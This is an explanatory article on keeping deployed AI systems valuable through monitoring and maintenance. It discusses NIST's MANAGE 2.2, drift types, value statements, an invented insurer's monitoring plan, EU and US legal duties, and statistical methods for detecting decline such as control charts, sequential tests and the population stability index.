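# Keeping deployed AI systems useful: monitoring, reports of concern, and the means to update

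## Why AI systems lose value after launch

Monitoring and maintenance keep an AI system useful after an organisation deploys it. The people responsible measure its performance, collect reports from those who use it or are affected by its decisions, look for the cause when it gets worse, and then repair, replace or retire it. Ordinary software needs upkeep too, but a payroll program will keep computing a deduction the same way, and if the tax law changes, a programmer can find the line to edit. A system that learned its behaviour from past data has no such line, and it can get worse even when nothing inside it has changed.

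Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a running system's configuration as its code, a snapshot of its data, the definitions of its features (quantities that software computes from raw data and feeds to the model), the model's learned parameters, any prompts, and the computing environment. What users observe depends on all of these. Alenezi counts a configuration as acceptable when it stays within a tolerance on every chosen measure, such as accuracy, delay or cost, over a chosen set of test cases. But the distribution of real cases changes over time, so a configuration that was acceptable at launch can become unacceptable even if nobody changes it. Rerunning the launch test may not reveal this, since the test cases are as old as the model. Alenezi therefore considers a system healthy when its configuration always meets the current specification,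 which means someone has to keep both the system and the specification up to date.

A deployed AI system includes the people who work with it. A hypothetical insurer, for example, receives 10,000 claims a month. A model scores each claim, and software pays the low-scoring ones at once and flags the rest for investigators. The deployed system includes the claim form, the data feeds, the model, the servers and the investigators. If the investigators stop reading the flags, the system has failed, however accurate the model is. The system's value is its benefit to the insurer, staff and claimants, minus the harm from its errors and its running costs, compared with handling the claims another way.

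### The task as NIST defines it

In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide. The chapter *AI RMF Core* groups the outcomes an organisation should reach under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Outcome MANAGE 2.2 reads: "Mechanisms are in place and applied to sustain the value of deployed AI systems." NIST does not specify a method. Related outcomes cover resources and non-AI alternatives (MANAGE 2.1), switching off a system whose results no longer fit its intended use (MANAGE 2.4), and the monitoring plan, including appeals and incident response (MANAGE 4.1).

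NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the companion Playbook, explains that a system's performance and trustworthiness can shift once it is in operation. NIST calls this drift and warns that it can lower the system's value to the organisation and make harm more likely. Regular monitoring helps the organisation notice the shift and then avoid, accept, mitigate or transfer the risk. NIST wants the monitoring to cover effects on people as well as the system's functioning; one of its examples is restricting what a recommender shows to minors. The suggested actions include setting business rules that limit outputs in certain contexts, tracking how people and the system work together, and reviewing contracts and warranties. NIST also suggests collecting feedback from end users and affected groups, including on harm that changing or retiring the system might cause without the developers seeing it.

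None of those actions is a channel for the organisation's own staff. NIST brings one in through a crosswalk, a table that matches each outcome to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. MANAGE 2.2 has eight matches. Two concern the objectives and processes of responsible development, and one concerns verification and validation. The other five are the reporting of concerns, operation and monitoring, data for developing and enhancing the system, resources, and continual improvement. Reporting of concerns, on which ISO has separate guidance, appears in no other row of the table. So an organisation that buys a monitoring dashboard has dealt with perhaps one entry in eight. It still needs people who will speak up, fresh data for a repair, a budget, and a routine that turns findings into changes. (NIST made the crosswalk against the final draft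 of the standard, so anyone preparing for certification should check the clause numbers in the published edition.)

NIST is now replacing the framework. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note at the top of NIST's online *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). MANAGE 2.2 mentions none of these. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", whose diagram keeps the four functions. SI stands for "super intelligence", but US agencies now apply that term to ordinary systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the national bank regulator, uses it in OCC (2026) for software that decides on credit, detects fraud or serves customers. Neither the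 draft nor version 1.0 is binding, but an organisation that cites "MANAGE 2.2" in its policies should be ready for the number or the wording to change. NIST will update the Playbook only after it has revised the framework.

### Six causes of lost value

NIST uses "drift" broadly, and statisticians make finer distinctions within part of what it covers. They write x for what the system receives about a case and y for the correct answer or real outcome. The probability of meeting a given case with a given answer is P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. A predictive model learns an approximation of P(y|x) from one period and one population, and any of these probabilities can change afterwards.

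Suppose a pharmacy chain uses speech recognition to take telephone orders, then opens branches in another region. The new callers ask for the same medicines, but in accents that were rare in the training recordings. The distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, while the probability of each output given the input, P(y|x), has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The harm depends on where the new inputs fall. A model is usually least accurate on the kinds of input that were rare in its training data, but average accuracy may rise if the new callers speak more clearly than the old ones.

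Outcomes can also become more or less common, which changes P(y). This is called label shift when each kind of outcome still looks the same as before, so that P(x|y) stays fixed. Suppose that 4% of the invented insurer's 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, and that the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Investigators then receive 320 fraudulent claims and 480 honest ones, so 40% of the flags are right. If fraud falls to 1% and the model still flags the same share of each kind of claim, investigators receive 80 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 14% of the flags are right. Overall accuracy still rises slightly, from 94.4% to 94.9%, so a manager who watched only that figure would think the system had improved.

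Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the input. For example, when interest rates rise, a property website's price estimator may become inaccurate because buyers will pay less for the same three-bedroom house on the same street, and nothing in the description of the house reflects the change. When only the frequency of outcomes has changed, an engineer can often fix the model by rescaling its scores or moving the threshold. After concept drift, the model generally needs new examples with correct answers, which may take months to reach an insurer. The categories overlap in practice, since a fall in fraud also lowers P(y|x) for a typical claim, and a recession may cause every kind of drift at once.

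Sometimes the organisation or its supplier changes the system, perhaps unintentionally. For example, a delivery firm's mapping team might switch a distance field from miles to kilometres without anyone adjusting the arrival-time model, which would then treat every trip as about 60% longer. In Alenezi's notation, this is a change in d or f while the model's parameters θ stay the same. With a rented language model, θ itself may change if the supplier releases a new version under the same name.

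The way people use a system also changes. A translator who corrects machine drafts may check every sentence in the first month but only skim by the sixth, so errors the translator used to catch reach the client. Another translator, embarrassed once by a bad draft, may retype everything from scratch, and the firm then pays for a tool that saves no time. Over-trust and neglect can both result from one of the other causes. The insurer's investigators used to find fraud in two out of five flags and now find it in one out of seven, so they have good reason to stop reading the flags carefully.

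Finally, a system can lose value without getting worse, because something better or cheaper has appeared. For example, a law office pays for a specialist transcription service, and then its ordinary office software adds transcription of similar quality. The office will notice this only if somebody compares the system with the alternatives again, because the system's accuracy won't have changed. This is a reason to read MANAGE 2.2 together with the question about alternatives in MANAGE 2.1.

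### How commonly models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tried to measure how often models get worse as the time since their last training grows. They tested four standard types of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) on 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four hospital outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and the closing prices of 11 shares. They kept only pairings of model and dataset in which the model predicted well at the start, explaining roughly 70 to 90% of the variance, and only datasets without abrupt jumps in the quantity to predict.

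For each pairing, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation used a random launch date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from dT days after launch. They measured the relative error, E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀), where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means no ageing, while a value of 2 means the squared error has doubled, which makes the typical miss about 41% larger.

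Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings. Some models declined slowly, while others ran well for about a year and then failed sharply. In a third group, the median error stayed tolerable but the gap between good and bad results widened, a problem that an average would have hidden. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then failed, while ridge regression stayed accurate. Errors in the hospital and airport models rose and fell over a 365-day cycle although the raw data showed no seasonal pattern, which suggests that a single review six months after launch could make a model look better or worse than it usually is.

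The 91% figure may include rises in error too small for a user to notice, because the paper gives no threshold for what counted as degradation. It also describes models that nobody retrained. Eleven of the 32 datasets are share prices, which can rise above the range in one year of training data. A random forest cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data, which probably explains some of the decline. Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data and that its true causes lie in the models. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they screened out sudden jumps in the outcome but report no test for slow changes in P(y|x). They do establish that an engineer cannot tell from a plot of the data which model will fail, or when.

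Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it may change how a model treats people even as it improves accuracy. In one study, refitting a model of patient waiting times on successive three-month windows changed the size, and even the sign, of the influence of a patient's age and gender.

*Dyport*, a 2024 benchmark for programs that propose new biomedical hypotheses, provides similar but narrower evidence. It includes an experiment with models fixed at 2015 and tested on each year from 2016 to 2022. Every model's predictive performance fell gradually. This is expected in a field where new findings keep accumulating, and the rate of decline can't be applied to an insurer's claims. The 91% from the 2022 study is not an estimate for today's language models and agents either, because that study tested conventional models that predict a single number.

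### Where the practice comes from

In 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, devised the control chart to deal with a similar problem in factories. An inspector plots a measurement from each batch against the process's usual average, with limits on either side (conventionally three standard deviations), and looks for a cause when a point falls outside them. AI engineers use a recorded baseline in the same way, to separate ordinary variation from a change worth investigating. Their task is often harder because an inspector can measure a bolt immediately, while the outcome of an AI system's decision may take much longer to learn. An insurer, for example, may not find out for a year whether a claim was honest.

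Much of the daily routine of maintaining deployed AI systems came from software operations: small releases, constant measurement of the running service, and a quick way to restore the previous version. Alenezi describes a progression from DevOps, which joined the building and running of software, to MLOps for learned models and LLMOps for language models, where engineers often revise a prompt or a collection of documents. NIST's reading list for MANAGE 2.2 includes Chaos Monkey, a Netflix tool that shuts down servers at random so that engineers have to build services that survive the shutdowns. Elsewhere in the same chapter, NIST cites 2011 guidance on model risk in which the Federal Reserve already expected banks to keep checking the models they were using.

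The closest precedent for reports of concern is drug safety. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before it was withdrawn in the early 1960s. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, under which doctors report suspected reactions without having to prove that the drug caused them. Such reports can reveal harms too rare to appear in trials. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, while a million prescriptions will produce about a hundred cases. Pre-launch tests of an AI system can miss rare harms for the same reason, and the AI Incident Database collects reports of harm after release. Like drug reports, these reports count suspected harms but not the uses that caused none, so a jump in reports may mean a more dangerous product, more people using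 it, or news coverage.

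## Stating what the system is worth and planning how to watch it

To notice that a system has lost value, an organisation needs a record of what the value was. A value statement records, usually in less than a page, who benefits from the system, the consequences of an error and who bears them, and how the organisation would do the job without the system. This alternative needs the most thought, because an impressive system may be barely better than a simple rule or the staff who did the job before. The alternative is also hard to reconstruct later, because once the system takes over the easy cases, the remaining staff see only the difficult ones, and their speed and accuracy no longer show how they would perform on the whole caseload.

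The US Department of Defense already requires a similar document, a "Value Assessment", when it plans a software programme, according to Lugo and Davis (2026) in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They traced an imaginary AI programme through the department's rules and found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift. A programme office could therefore complete the assessment and still have no rule for what to do when the system's value falls.

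*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process for outside assessors. It covers every stage from the value proposition to monitoring, because many earlier tools focused on the technical stages in between. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency. The early results were encouraging, but the researchers do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes.

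### The insurer's sums

Suppose the invented insurer now receives 10,000 claims a week. The system pays 6,000 automatically and sends the rest to adjusters, the employees who decide claims by hand. The insurer's statement of the system's value might read: "The system saves adjusters time on simple claims and gets claimants their money sooner. Without it, an adjuster would decide every claim. A wrong payment costs the insurer $200 on average."

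An adjuster takes 10 minutes over a simple claim and costs $50 an hour, so 6,000 automatic payments a week save 1,000 hours, or $50,000. Two per cent of the payments, or 120, are wrong, and each error costs $200, for a total of $24,000. Running costs are $6,000, which leaves a net value of $20,000 a week. The formula for net value is V = N(s − ec) − R, where N is the number of automatic payments, s the saving on each ($8.33), e the error rate, c the cost of an error and R the running costs.

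| Invented case | Time saved | Wrong payments | Running costs | Net value a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors at $200 | $50,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| 3% errors at $200 | $50,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 2% errors at $300 | $50,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| About 3.7% errors at $200 | $50,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

A rise in errors from 2% to 3% removes 60% of the net value, because one wrong payment cancels the saving on 24 correct ones. A manager who saw accuracy fall from 98% to 97% might think the change too small to discuss.

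These sums assume that adjusters never make mistakes, which understates the system's value. If adjusters would have wrongly paid 1% of the same claims, the system would add only 60 wrong payments a week. Its net value would then be $32,000, and it would break even at an error rate of about 4.7%. The insurer should therefore measure its adjusters' error rate before launch.

Another assumption that favours the system is that the insurer will use all 1,000 hours, for example to clear a backlog or hire fewer people. If half of them go unused, the saving falls from $50,000 to $25,000 and the system loses $5,000 a week, even though the model performs as well as before. The statement also gives no dollar value for faster payment, which claimants may care about more than anything else in it.

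### Four levels of measurement

An organisation can measure a deployed system at four levels. The lowest is whether the service is running, which engineers check through uptime, response times and computing bills. The second is the quality of the output, in this case the share of automatic payments that are correct. The third is whether the task got done, meaning the claim is settled and nobody has to reopen it. The highest is the value gained, in this case the $20,000.

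The lower levels are popular because the numbers arrive sooner and cost less to collect. But each leaves out information needed at the next level. A server log can't show whether a payment was right. An error rate counts wrong payments but not their size, so in the table's third case, where the average wrong payment rises from $200 to $300, accuracy stays at 98% while the value falls by 60%. A count of settled claims would be the same in all four cases. Conversely, if the system goes down for an hour at night and works through the queue before morning, the service level looks bad but the insurer has lost almost nothing.

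Software development offers unusually good evidence of how far the levels can diverge, because programmers' tools record every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year might have been using AI privately.

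The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Programmers who adopted all of them produced about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), and worked on 50% more projects. But releases, the packaged versions that users receive, rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity below 1 means more of one input cannot easily make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose code and human review contributed equally to one stage of the work. At that elasticity, doubling the code while review stayed fixed would raise the stage's output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

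The gains shrank further when the software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that more new apps had generally been released since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users need longer to find good ones, and the data do not show which. The study excludes software that companies write for internal use, so its findings may not apply to an insurer's own programmers.

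*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. The main estimate of the increase linked to each developer's own use of AI is smaller, at 1.46-fold, though developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

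The company met its target, but its measure did not capture other changes. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled most of the gap. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The monthly spending could still be small compared with a developer's salary.

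He and colleagues found little sign that people met the target without doing more work, which is the usual worry about such targets. The typical pull request grew, the additional pull requests included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, and the share that developers later reversed stayed flat. But they say explicitly that these checks do not show the value of the added code. So even with 28 months of detailed records, the company had good evidence that tasks were getting done, rough evidence about quality, and none about value. Neither study is about a system in decline, but if the levels can diverge this much while a technology is improving, an organisation can't assume that they will fall together when a system gets worse.

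### The monitoring plan

The value statement sets out what to protect, and the monitoring plan specifies who will check it, how often, and how they will respond to a bad result. For each measure, the plan records a baseline, a threshold and an owner with the authority to act. The insurer's plan might look like this.

| Measure | Invented baseline | How often | Threshold and action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
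| Claims waiting over an hour for a decision | Under 50 | Continuously | 500: send new claims to adjusters | Engineer on duty |
| Wrong automatic payments | 2% | Weekly, over the latest four weeks | 2.5%: check more claims and look for a cause. 3%: pay only the safest claims automatically. 3.5%: stop automatic payment | Head of claims quality |
| Settled claims that someone reopens | 1% | Monthly | 2%: review the reopened claims | Claims manager |
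| Net value a week | $20,000 | Quarterly | $10,000: compare the alternatives again | Claims director |

The insurer bases its thresholds for wrong payments on the value statement. At a 2.5% error rate the system is still worth $14,000 a week, so the insurer only looks more closely. At 3.5% it is worth $2,000 a week, and the insurer stops the system then rather than waiting for the break-even point, because its figures are always a few weeks old.

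They are also uncertain. Suppose that adjusters recheck 200 randomly chosen automatic payments a week without seeing the model's scores. This takes about 33 hours and uses $1,667 of the $6,000 for running costs. They should find about four wrong payments if the true rate is 2% and six if it is 3%, but chance alone often moves the count by two. Four weeks of checks cover 800 payments and make the two rates easier to tell apart, with 16 wrong payments expected at 2% and 24 at 3%. But a system whose true rate is still 2% will reach the 2.5% threshold in nearly one four-week period out of five. That many false alarms is tolerable if the response is to check more claims, but reaching the threshold would be a poor reason to shut the system down. Checking 800 payments every week would give the answer sooner, but it would cost $6,667, more than all the running costs.

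The plan also has to name the subgroups to measure separately. Suppose that 600 of the 6,000 automatic payments are for travel claims and that 6.5% of these are wrong, against 1.5% of the others. The overall rate is still 2%, so the main measure looks fine. But the travel claims save $5,000 of adjusters' time and cost $7,800 in wrong payments. The insurer would raise the system's net value from $20,000 to $22,800 a week by sending them back to adjusters. Automatic payment is worthwhile only for claims with less than about a 4.2% chance of error, because it saves $8.33 of adjusters' time per claim and a wrong payment costs $200. The insurer should also compare groups of claimants by region, age or language, because a system can be profitable overall and treat one of these groups badly.

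Along with an accuracy figure, the insurer should record in its baseline the mix of claims, the version of every component, the adjusters' own speed and error rate, and how it measured each of these. Once it can, it should also compare each month with the same month a year earlier, because Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in their hospital and airport models.

### What NIST found practitioners were missing

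Published guidance gives few of these numbers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied what practitioners do and where they get stuck. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for experts from federal agencies, another was for outside experts, and the largest had 157 attendees from a NIST consortium. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two researchers then sorted statements from the workshops and excerpts from the papers by theme.

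They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended. For the insurer, this includes the rate of wrong payments.
- **Operational:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, such as the servers and data feeds.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system work together, for example whether adjusters still read the reasons that the system gives for referring a claim.
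- **Security:** exposure to attack and misuse, including by claimants who learn what kind of false claim gets through.
- **Compliance:** whether the system follows the relevant laws, standards and policies.
- **Large-scale impacts:** wider effects on people, which may be invisible in any single case.

The categories help an organisation check for omissions. Human factors, for instance, made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. But none of the six measures whether the system is worth more than the alternative. An organisation could fill in every category and still not know whether to keep the system, so it has to add that measure itself.

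Participants named baselines as one of the gaps. One asked, "Were performance baselines established?" Others wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Participants also lacked ground truth, the correct answers needed to judge a system, because these often arrive late, cost too much or never come. The insurer has this problem too, since its rechecks compare the system with an adjuster's opinion, and a clever fraud may fool both the system and the adjuster.

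Choosing measures also carries two hazards. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The insurer can guard against this by not paying its head of claims quality a bonus for a low error rate. The streetlight effect is the habit of searching where data is plentiful, which for a deployed system usually means the server logs.

Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should do the monitoring, how often, and what should happen after an alarm. Rao and colleagues leave these questions open and also report complaints about cost and staffing. Their report collects the views of people who chose to attend, and it does not estimate how many organisations lack a baseline. But these experienced practitioners could not point to a standard answer, so waiting for one could delay an organisation's plan for a long time.

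### Legal duties to monitor

For some systems, monitoring is also a legal duty. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the supplier, to collect and review experience from the system's use and to identify any need for correction. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the plan, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. A separate article sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

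The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay mainly to technical standards not being ready.

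The postponement does not mention the chapter containing Article 72, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed, and until they apply, the Article 72 duty probably has little practical effect. The deployer's own duty to monitor, in Article 26, is also postponed.

The Act's rules apply to a system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A large repair could therefore bring a full set of new obligations, which gives some organisations a reason to leave an ageing system alone. These obligations may not apply to the insurer, because Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling.

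The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to federal agencies in April 2025. M-25-21 covers the agencies' own use of AI and, as Rao and colleagues note, requires continuous monitoring. It gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for uses with a high impact on people. M-25-22 covers AI purchases and applies to tenders from autumn 2025 onward. Neither memorandum binds private companies directly, though a company that sells to an agency may find monitoring terms in its contract.

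US banks have guidance that is more detailed but has less force. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance. It describes much of what a monitoring plan contains: comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, setting performance thresholds, naming the people responsible, and considering adjusting or rebuilding a model that keeps missing the thresholds. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code or data.

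The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe or unlawful practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the Federal Reserve considers them too new and fast-changing. A bank that uses a language model to read loan applications must therefore work out its own controls. As of July 2026, the regulators were still planning a public request for information on such systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

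## Detecting decline in systems that predict or classify

A prediction or classification is either right or wrong, so the surest way to find out whether a model has declined is to collect correct answers and count its errors. But correct answers cost money and often come late. Some methods need few or none, but they have to assume more, usually that the same kind of case still leads to the same outcome.

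### Random audits and control charts

Under the insurer's plan, adjusters recheck randomly chosen payments. If they rechecked only the payments that drew complaints, they would learn little about the error rate, because few people complain about being paid too much.

The number of audits depends on how small a rise in errors the insurer wants to notice. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives this formula for a test that looks only for a rise:

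N ≥ ((z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ)²

Here p₀ is the usual error rate, p₁ is the rate worth detecting and δ is the difference between them. The chance of a false alarm is α, and the chance of missing a real rise is β. If the insurer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detection, the two z values, which come from the normal distribution, are 1.645 and 0.842. For a rise from 2% to 3%:

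N ≥ ((1.645 × 0.140 + 0.842 × 0.171) / 0.01)² ≈ 1,400

At 100 audits a week, this takes 14 weeks. A 3% error rate makes the system worth $12,000 a week less, so the insurer will have lost $168,000 by then.

| Invented rise in errors | Audits needed | Weeks at 100 a week | Value lost each week | Value lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 5,200 | 52 | $6,000 | $312,000 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 14 | $12,000 | $168,000 |
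| 2% to 4% | 390 | 4 | $24,000 | $96,000 |

The smallest rise costs the most because it takes much longer to detect. With the 200 audits a week in its monitoring plan, the insurer would need seven weeks to detect a rise to 3% and would lose $84,000. The extra 100 audits cost about $43,000 a year in adjusters' time, so they pay for themselves if such a rise happens at least about once every two years.

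The formula treats the 2% baseline as exactly known. If the insurer estimated the baseline from an earlier audit, it would need about 3,000 claims from each period.

Shewhart's control chart is quicker when the decline is large. With 200 audits a week and a usual error rate of 2%, one standard error is about 1 percentage point. The conventional upper limit is three standard errors above the usual rate, or just under 5%, so the insurer would investigate if it found ten or more wrong payments in a week, compared with the usual four.

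Chance alone would produce ten about once in two and a half years. If the true rate jumped to 8%, the chart would show it in the first week more than nine times out of ten. But if the rate rose only to 3%, each week would have about an 8% chance of passing the limit, and the average wait would be 12 weeks. (These figures use exact binomial probabilities. NIST suggests the normal approximation only when a sample should contain at least five errors, which at a 2% rate means 250 claims.)

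Small, lasting rises are easier to see on a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. The insurer subtracts five from each week's count of wrong payments, because five is halfway between the four expected at 2% and the six expected at 3%. It adds each result to a running total, which it sets to zero whenever the total would fall below zero. At 2% the total keeps returning to zero, while at 3% it climbs by about one a week until it reaches a limit the insurer has chosen.

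### Testing every week

The 1,400-audit calculation assumes that the insurer tests only once, after collecting all the audits. Few managers would wait that long. Suppose they instead run a 5% test on each week's new audits. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, after 14 weeks, and 93% after a year. If they keep retesting all the audits collected so far, the risk grows more slowly, but if they continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually.

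Sequential tests allow repeated checks. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a version that works like a bet. The insurer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the error rate is above 2%. Each wrong payment multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each correct payment multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 1. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching $20 to one in 20. So the insurer can check after every audit, raise the alarm at $20, and keep the risk of a false alarm to 5%.

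If the true rate is 3%, the stake takes about 1,400 audits on average to reach $20, about as many as before. The benefit comes when the decline is worse than the insurer planned for. If the rate is 6%, the stake reaches $20 after a little over 200 audits on average, so the alarm comes after about two weeks instead of 14.

But this test is slow after a long period of good performance. After a year at 2%, with 100 audits a week, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 1/24,000 of a dollar. If the rate then rose to 3%, the insurer would need most of another year just to get back to $1. It can avoid this by resetting the stake to $1 whenever it falls lower, which turns the bet into a form of CUSUM. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, so the insurer has to set the limit above $20 to keep false alarms acceptably rare. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts to monitor whether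 credit models still pick out the right loans, even if the overall number of defaults has changed.

The baseline is also uncertain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that allows for this by raising an alarm only when a lower bound on the live error rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline plus a tolerance. If the insurer's baseline might be as high as 2.4% and it tolerates a rise of 0.5 percentage points, it would wait until it was confident that the live rate was above 2.9%. This standard is demanding, and because the live rate is an average over the whole monitoring period, a long run of good results can again hide a recent decline.

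### Comparing the inputs with the baseline

An organisation can compare its current inputs with those at launch without knowing any correct answers. Banks do this because they may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower will default, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain. Their usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides a quantity into bins and compares each bin's share at launch, qⱼ, with its share now, Pⱼ:

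PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

The index is zero if no bin's share has changed, and any bin whose share grows or shrinks adds to it. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 is worth investigating, and a higher value means a large shift.

Suppose the insurer launches a phone app, and customers start to file their claims sooner after an incident.

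| Invented example: days from incident to claim | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| 1 to 3 | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| 4 to 14 | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| More than 14 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| **All claims** | 100% | 100% | **0.37** |

A PSI of 0.37 is well into the range for a large shift. But if the system wrongly pays 2% of the claims in every row, it makes just as many mistakes as before, and the shift has cost the insurer nothing.

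Suppose instead that fraudsters learn which small claims the system pays without question, and submit false ones that look the same. The share of claims in each bin does not change, so the PSI is zero, but the error rate rises from 2% to 3% and the insurer loses $12,000 a week. A more sophisticated comparison of the inputs would not help, because P(y|x) has changed and the inputs have not.

The population stability index (PSI) may detect a real problem without identifying it. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a credit model treats frequent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender checks the whole population's credit records for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every record. The borrowers are no riskier, but the model scores them as if they were. The PSI would rise in the same way if the bank had attracted a different kind of customer, so someone has to investigate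 the cause. Analysts should also check each input separately, since two shifts may push the average predicted risk in opposite directions and cancel out.

The rule of thumb ignores sample size. With ten bins and 100 claims, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 and pushes it above 0.1 about one time in three. With four bins and 6,000 claims, an ordinary significance test would detect a PSI as low as 0.0013, which is far too small to matter. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives standard errors for the index and warns that a single bin with very few cases can dominate it. As one alternative, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two distributions, which a claims manager can understand without a rule of thumb. In the table, the overlap is 10% + 30% + 25% + 10%, or 75%.

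Images and free text don't divide neatly into bins, so engineers compare them with other tests, often run on numerical summaries produced by a neural network. These tests, too, detect a change without showing whether it does any harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to newer sequential methods designed to raise an alarm only when a shift makes performance worse, which requires some information about errors.

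### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Many models give a probability with each answer. If a model is calibrated, meaning that answers with 96% confidence are right 96% of the time, its average confidence estimates its accuracy. Suppose the insurer's model gives every payment a confidence of either 99% or 96%.

| Invented week | Payments at 99% confidence | Payments at 96% confidence | Estimated errors | Actual errors |
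|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual week | 4,000 | 2,000 | 120 (2%) | 120 (2%) |
| More difficult claims arrive | 2,000 | 4,000 | 180 (3%) | 180 (3%) |
| Fraudsters imitate safe claims | 4,000 | 2,000 | 120 (2%) | 180 (3%) |

In the second row, the method detects the decline within a week and without any audits. In the third row, it misses the same decline because the model is now wrong about 2.5% of the payments to which it assigns 99% confidence, and its confidence scores don't reflect those errors.

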